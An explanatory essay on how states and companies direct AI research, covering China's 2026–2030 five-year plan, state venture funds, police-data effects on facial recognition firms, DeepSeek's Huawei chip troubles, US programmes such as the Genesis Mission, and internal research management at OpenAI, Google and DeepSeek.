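China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 makes its firmest commitments on chips. The government promises "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in integrated circuits, basic software and four other fields, according to EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*. The government also plans feasibility studies for very large computing clusters. Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* describes the plan as the first major national policy document to mention artificial general intelligence (AGI),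 but notes that the plan treats it only as something to explore. Trivium China interprets this cautious wording as a sign that Beijing isn't yet convinced that scaling up current methods is the only route to AGI.

Some parts of the five-year plan would move decisions away from the centre by giving scientists on state projects and leading companies more say over technical approaches and budgets. The plan also backs "race-track" selection, in which several teams compete on the same task, much like the parallel research that Nelson recommended.

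| Document | What it directs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI plan, 2017 | Dates for catching up and leading, size of the industry, broad research topics | Technical approach, largely left to companies |
| AI Plus, 2025 | Adoption rates, compute, data, open source | Model designs and training methods |
| Five-year plan, 2026–2030 | Domestic chips and software, computing clusters, datasets | The route to general AI, and what the "unconventional measures" are |

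Competition can change a company's strategy when official encouragement has not. The 2017 plan favoured open source, but the search company Baidu kept its leading models closed until 2025. It then released ERNIE 4.5 with open weights and, according to Epoch AI, cited DeepSeek as a reason.

### Government data and facial recognition

The best evidence that the Chinese state has sped up AI development comes from facial recognition. Companies that run these systems for the police can also train their software on police video. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) identified 7,837 Chinese facial recognition companies and matched them to government contracts from 2013 to 2019. Some police forces had many more cameras per resident than others, so some contracts probably came with much more data.

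They compared each company's output before and after its first police contract. They then compared companies whose contracts came from areas with many cameras with companies whose contracts came from areas with few. The second comparison removes any benefit that all police contracts bring, such as money or political connections. After three years, and after adjusting for general trends, the first group had gained 7.7 commercial software products and the second 5.8:

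7.7 − 5.8 = 1.9

The extra data led to about 1.9 more commercial products per company (with a margin of error of about 1.1), a 20% increase on the level before the contract. Software for government customers also rose, by 2.9 products, or 52%, so the police work didn't crowd out the commercial work.

Companies that won the data-rich contracts were older and better funded, and had already released more software (an average of 27 products, compared with 21 for the other companies). But a causal effect is still plausible, because the two groups' output had followed similar paths before the contracts and adjusting for these differences hardly changed the result. The number of products is a poor measure of their quality, but the result was similar when Beraja and colleagues counted only major releases.

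The result's implications for frontier models are less clear. The police wanted surveillance, and the commercial software was a by-product. Language models learn mostly from text, much of which companies can collect themselves. The datasets promised in the new five-year plan could matter more, because the Chinese state holds much data that private companies can't easily get. The study also compares companies within one field, so it can't show whether police demand drew engineers away from language models.

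### State investment funds

Chinese governments also steer AI by investing in companies. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) traces the money of 1,863 state funds through up to four layers of other funds to the companies that received it. By 2023 the state funds had invested in 9,623 AI companies. AI made up about 23% of the state funds' investments and 21% of private funds' investments, so the official priority on AI didn't make the two portfolios very different.

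State funds chose weaker companies than private funds did. At the time of investment, privately backed companies had produced on average three times as much software as state-backed ones. The state-backed companies then grew faster, by around 500% by the end of 2023, but the privately backed ones still produced more in total. Fast percentage growth is easier from a low starting point. A hypothetical company that goes from one product to six grows by 500%, while one that goes from three to twelve grows by 300% but is still ahead.

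In the study, 4,115 companies had both state and private investors, and the state invested first in about 71% of the cases examined. Private investors were much more likely to follow when a state fund had invested in a company directly than when it had invested through another fund. This suggests that private investors treat the state's choice as useful information, perhaps about which companies will fit future policy. Beraja and colleagues describe patterns rather than causes, so their findings don't show that state money made the companies better. They say it is still unclear whether the returns justify the spending.

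The study also defined AI very loosely. It counted any company whose official registration contained a word such as "robotics" or "big data", for a total of 1.4 million.

China's state venture funds may owe their growth more to budget rules than to AI plans. Cheng, Xu and Yang (2026), in *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China*, link this growth to a reform of China's budget law and find that state investments lean more towards manufacturing than private ones do. *Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China* also points to local leaders' career incentives and the difficulty of supervising such technical investments. State funds are spread more evenly across the country than private ones, which helps founders in poor provinces but is less useful to a frontier lab, which needs a great deal of money in one place.

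### Large models from state-backed institutes

State-backed institutes built some of China's first very large language models, but private labs soon overtook them. In June 2021, a year after OpenAI presented GPT-3, the Beijing Academy of AI announced Wu Dao 2.0, which had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. The comparison overstates Wu Dao's advantage, because its design used only a small part of the model for each word. Two months earlier, Huawei and Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state-backed institute in Shenzhen, had presented PanGu-α, with 200 billion parameters. They trained it on 2,048 of Huawei's own chips.

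Neither model was nearly as influential as GPT-3, and by 2025 companies made most of China's notable models. One explanation is that state-funded institutes have a reason to pursue numbers that impress officials, such as parameter counts. But they weren't alone in pursuing high parameter counts, since Alibaba, a private company, announced a model with 10 trillion parameters in 2021.

The institutes may have contributed more through people and shared tools. Tang Jie's group, for instance, linked Wu Dao to the start-up Zhipu. The Beijing Academy also develops FlagOS, software that lets models run on chips from different makers. According to the Hangzhou government's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026), the academy had adapted the smaller version of DeepSeek's V4 to more than eight kinds of chip by launch. A private lab has less reason to pay for this work because its competitors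 would benefit too.

### DeepSeek and Huawei's chips

The clearest reported case of Beijing influencing how a leading lab trains its models concerns DeepSeek's choice of chips. *DeepSeek delays new AI model amid Huawei chip issues* (2025) summarises a Financial Times report that the authorities encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's after the success of R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek had persistent technical problems when it tried to train its next model, R2, on the Ascend chips. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* adds that the team couldn't complete a successful training run even with Huawei's engineers on site. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the finished model. The problems were reportedly the main reason R2 missed a planned launch in May.

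V4, which came out in April 2026, raised similar questions. The evidence for the various claims differs a great deal:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| V4 can run on Huawei's chips | DeepSeek's own announcement |
| Attempts to train R2 on Huawei's chips failed | Three unnamed people |
| Adapting V4 to Chinese chips delayed it | A social media account linked to state television |
| DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia chips | Statements by US officials |

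The third claim comes from Bloomberg's *DeepSeek V4 delay shows shift to China chips, says CCTV account*, and the fourth from the Council on Foreign Relations. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of the smuggling and called it "farfetched", according to TechCentral.ie. DeepSeek named its training chips in the V3 paper but not in the V4 report.

If the account of R2 is right, the switch delayed DeepSeek by at least three months, though it released updates to its older models in the meantime. By the earlier estimate, the frontier's effective compute grows about 2.3-fold in three months. To make up for the delay, Chinese chips would have to more than double DeepSeek's usable compute in the long run. That is possible if export controls would otherwise leave DeepSeek with very few chips.

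Some of the benefit goes to other companies. The Information reported, citing five people, that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent ordered hundreds of thousands of Huawei's new chips so that they could offer V4 to their customers. Large orders give Huawei money and experience to improve its next chips. Training on Huawei's chips is also possible. Zhipu said it had trained an image generator entirely on them by January 2026, although image generators usually need far less compute than frontier language models.

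The pressure seems to have been informal and limited to hardware. Trivium China found no explicit call for a sweeping replacement of foreign technology in the main planning documents of March 2026. The *China Bulletin* (2026) of the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, says that China's leaders haven't pressed labs on training methods in the same way. Chinese labs may therefore have little choice of chips but a lot of freedom in how they use them.

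### American missions and military money

In his order for the Genesis Mission, the AI-for-science programme, President Trump told the Energy Department to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and datasets into one platform and train scientific models on it. He also gave the department 60 days to name at least 20 scientific challenges in fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors.

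OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed agreements to take part in the Genesis mission, but it doesn't set goals for their general models. It could still help frontier labs indirectly, for example through better chips or cheaper electricity. Any such benefit would take years, and no published study seems to have measured the mission's effect. Trivium China quotes an article in the journal of China's Central Party School that gives Genesis as an example of the unconventional methods other countries use.

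Military funding mostly directs how the armed forces use AI. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, mainly to develop AI agents for the department's work. The full $200 million would equal 0.4% of OpenAI's compute commitments for 2026, too little to influence how the company trains its main models. The department also asked Congress for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in its 2026 budget, much of it for drones and other vehicles.

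On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. It doesn't seem to have set research goals for any lab so far. Because an intelligence chief leads it, it may focus more on security than on research.

### Direction inside companies

OpenAI bet much more heavily on one approach than either government did. In 2019 its teams were still working on several very different projects, including a program that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 and a robot hand that could solve a Rubik's cube. Language models had begun as a small project led by Alec Radford. As larger models kept performing better, OpenAI's leaders moved more people and compute to them. The company presented GPT-3 in 2020 and later closed its robotics team.

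The bet succeeded, but another company, DeepMind, had to correct OpenAI's early mistake of favouring larger models over more training data. DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, outperformed an earlier DeepMind model four times its size trained with the same compute. A lab committed to one approach may be slow to notice such a mistake, so it helps if independent labs are testing alternatives.

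For years Google had two leading AI groups, Google Brain in California and DeepMind in London, and each trained its own large language models. In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google centralised this work by merging the groups under DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis. The combined group released its first Gemini model that December. In March 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place on a popular leaderboard based on users' votes.

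Sharing one cluster and one training run probably helped Google recover. But Google also spent far more on AI after ChatGPT appeared, and with no comparable company that stayed divided, the two effects are hard to separate. Under the earlier, looser arrangement, researchers at Google Brain and elsewhere in the company invented the Transformer, but Google failed to turn that lead into the best products.

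DeepSeek reportedly gives individual researchers more freedom. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese news company 36Kr in 2024 that DeepSeek's staff could use its chips for their own ideas without asking for approval. He gave the example of a new form of attention, the part of a Transformer that relates words to each other. One young researcher became interested in the idea, and DeepSeek formed a team that spent months making it work. The method helped cut the memory the V2 model needs to keep track of a long text by 93%.

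This account comes from the founder, who had good reason to make the company sound attractive to recruits. The freedom also depended on having spare chips. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a report that High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, had more than 10,000 of Nvidia's best chips by mid-2022, before American export controls began. A lab with fewer chips would have to ration them, so someone would have to choose between ideas.

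If Liang's account is right, DeepSeek gave its researchers more freedom than OpenAI did, even though China is famous for planning and the US government directs very little frontier research. The useful ideas at OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek also developed in similar ways. A few people worked on an idea with some independence, and managers assigned many more people and chips to it once it looked promising. Much of a manager's skill may therefore lie in deciding when to concentrate people and chips on one idea. However, these three labs were successful, and others may have done the same and failed.

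### The case for central priorities

A government can help most with inputs that take years to build and are useful whichever AI methods succeed, such as power lines, chip factories, doctoral programmes and shared datasets. A single company has little reason to pay for these because its competitors would benefit too. The history of science supports this argument for training in particular, since losing good teachers did lasting harm to German students.

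The argument for state direction is much stronger for chips in China than for data centres in America. American companies can buy the best chips, and they have built data centres without a national plan, on a scale that Epoch AI describes as larger than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme at their peaks. Chinese companies can't buy the best chips freely, and a private one would find it hard to justify years of spending on inferior chips for the sake of later independence.

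Even there, money and orders have a limited effect. Trivium China expects more subsidies and cheap credit for Chinese chipmakers, but points out that Beijing still has to wait for manufacturers such as SMIC to make progress. A lab that has to use their chips before they are ready suffers some of the effects of that delay.

### The case against them

Officials tend to reward what they can count. A mayor can report how many factories use AI or how many data centres the city has opened, but has no similar way to judge whether a new training method is promising. In March 2025 MIT Technology Review reported that many Chinese data centres built during the AI boom stood almost empty. It cited Chinese media reports that up to 80% of the newly built computing capacity was idle. Some centres were in remote places with cheap power, which suits training but makes it harder to serve customers quickly.

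If the figure is even roughly right, China was wasting chips while its best labs were short of them. Private investors also overbuild, and some of the empty centres may find customers as people use AI more. The new five-year plan includes a national system to monitor computing power and match it with demand. This system will help only if the idle chips are good enough and the labs can connect enough of them, since a large training run needs thousands of similar, closely linked chips.

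A government could also push too many researchers into one method. China's current plans mostly avoid this risk by not choosing a method. In the United States, private labs have crowded into one method without government direction. They all train large language models and then teach them to reason, partly because investors and customers want what already works, and partly because the same people move between the labs.

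Private ownership still makes it easier for someone with an unpopular idea to find another funder. This advantage shrinks if most of the money comes from investors who respond to the same signals. In China, state-backed and government-affiliated investors provided 20% of the money in yuan venture funds in 2014 and 41% in 2023, according to an investor quoted in KrASIA's *Beneath the bureaucracy*. Funds that belong to different cities may still back rival methods, but if they all follow the same national plan, a founder rejected by one will probably be rejected by the others.
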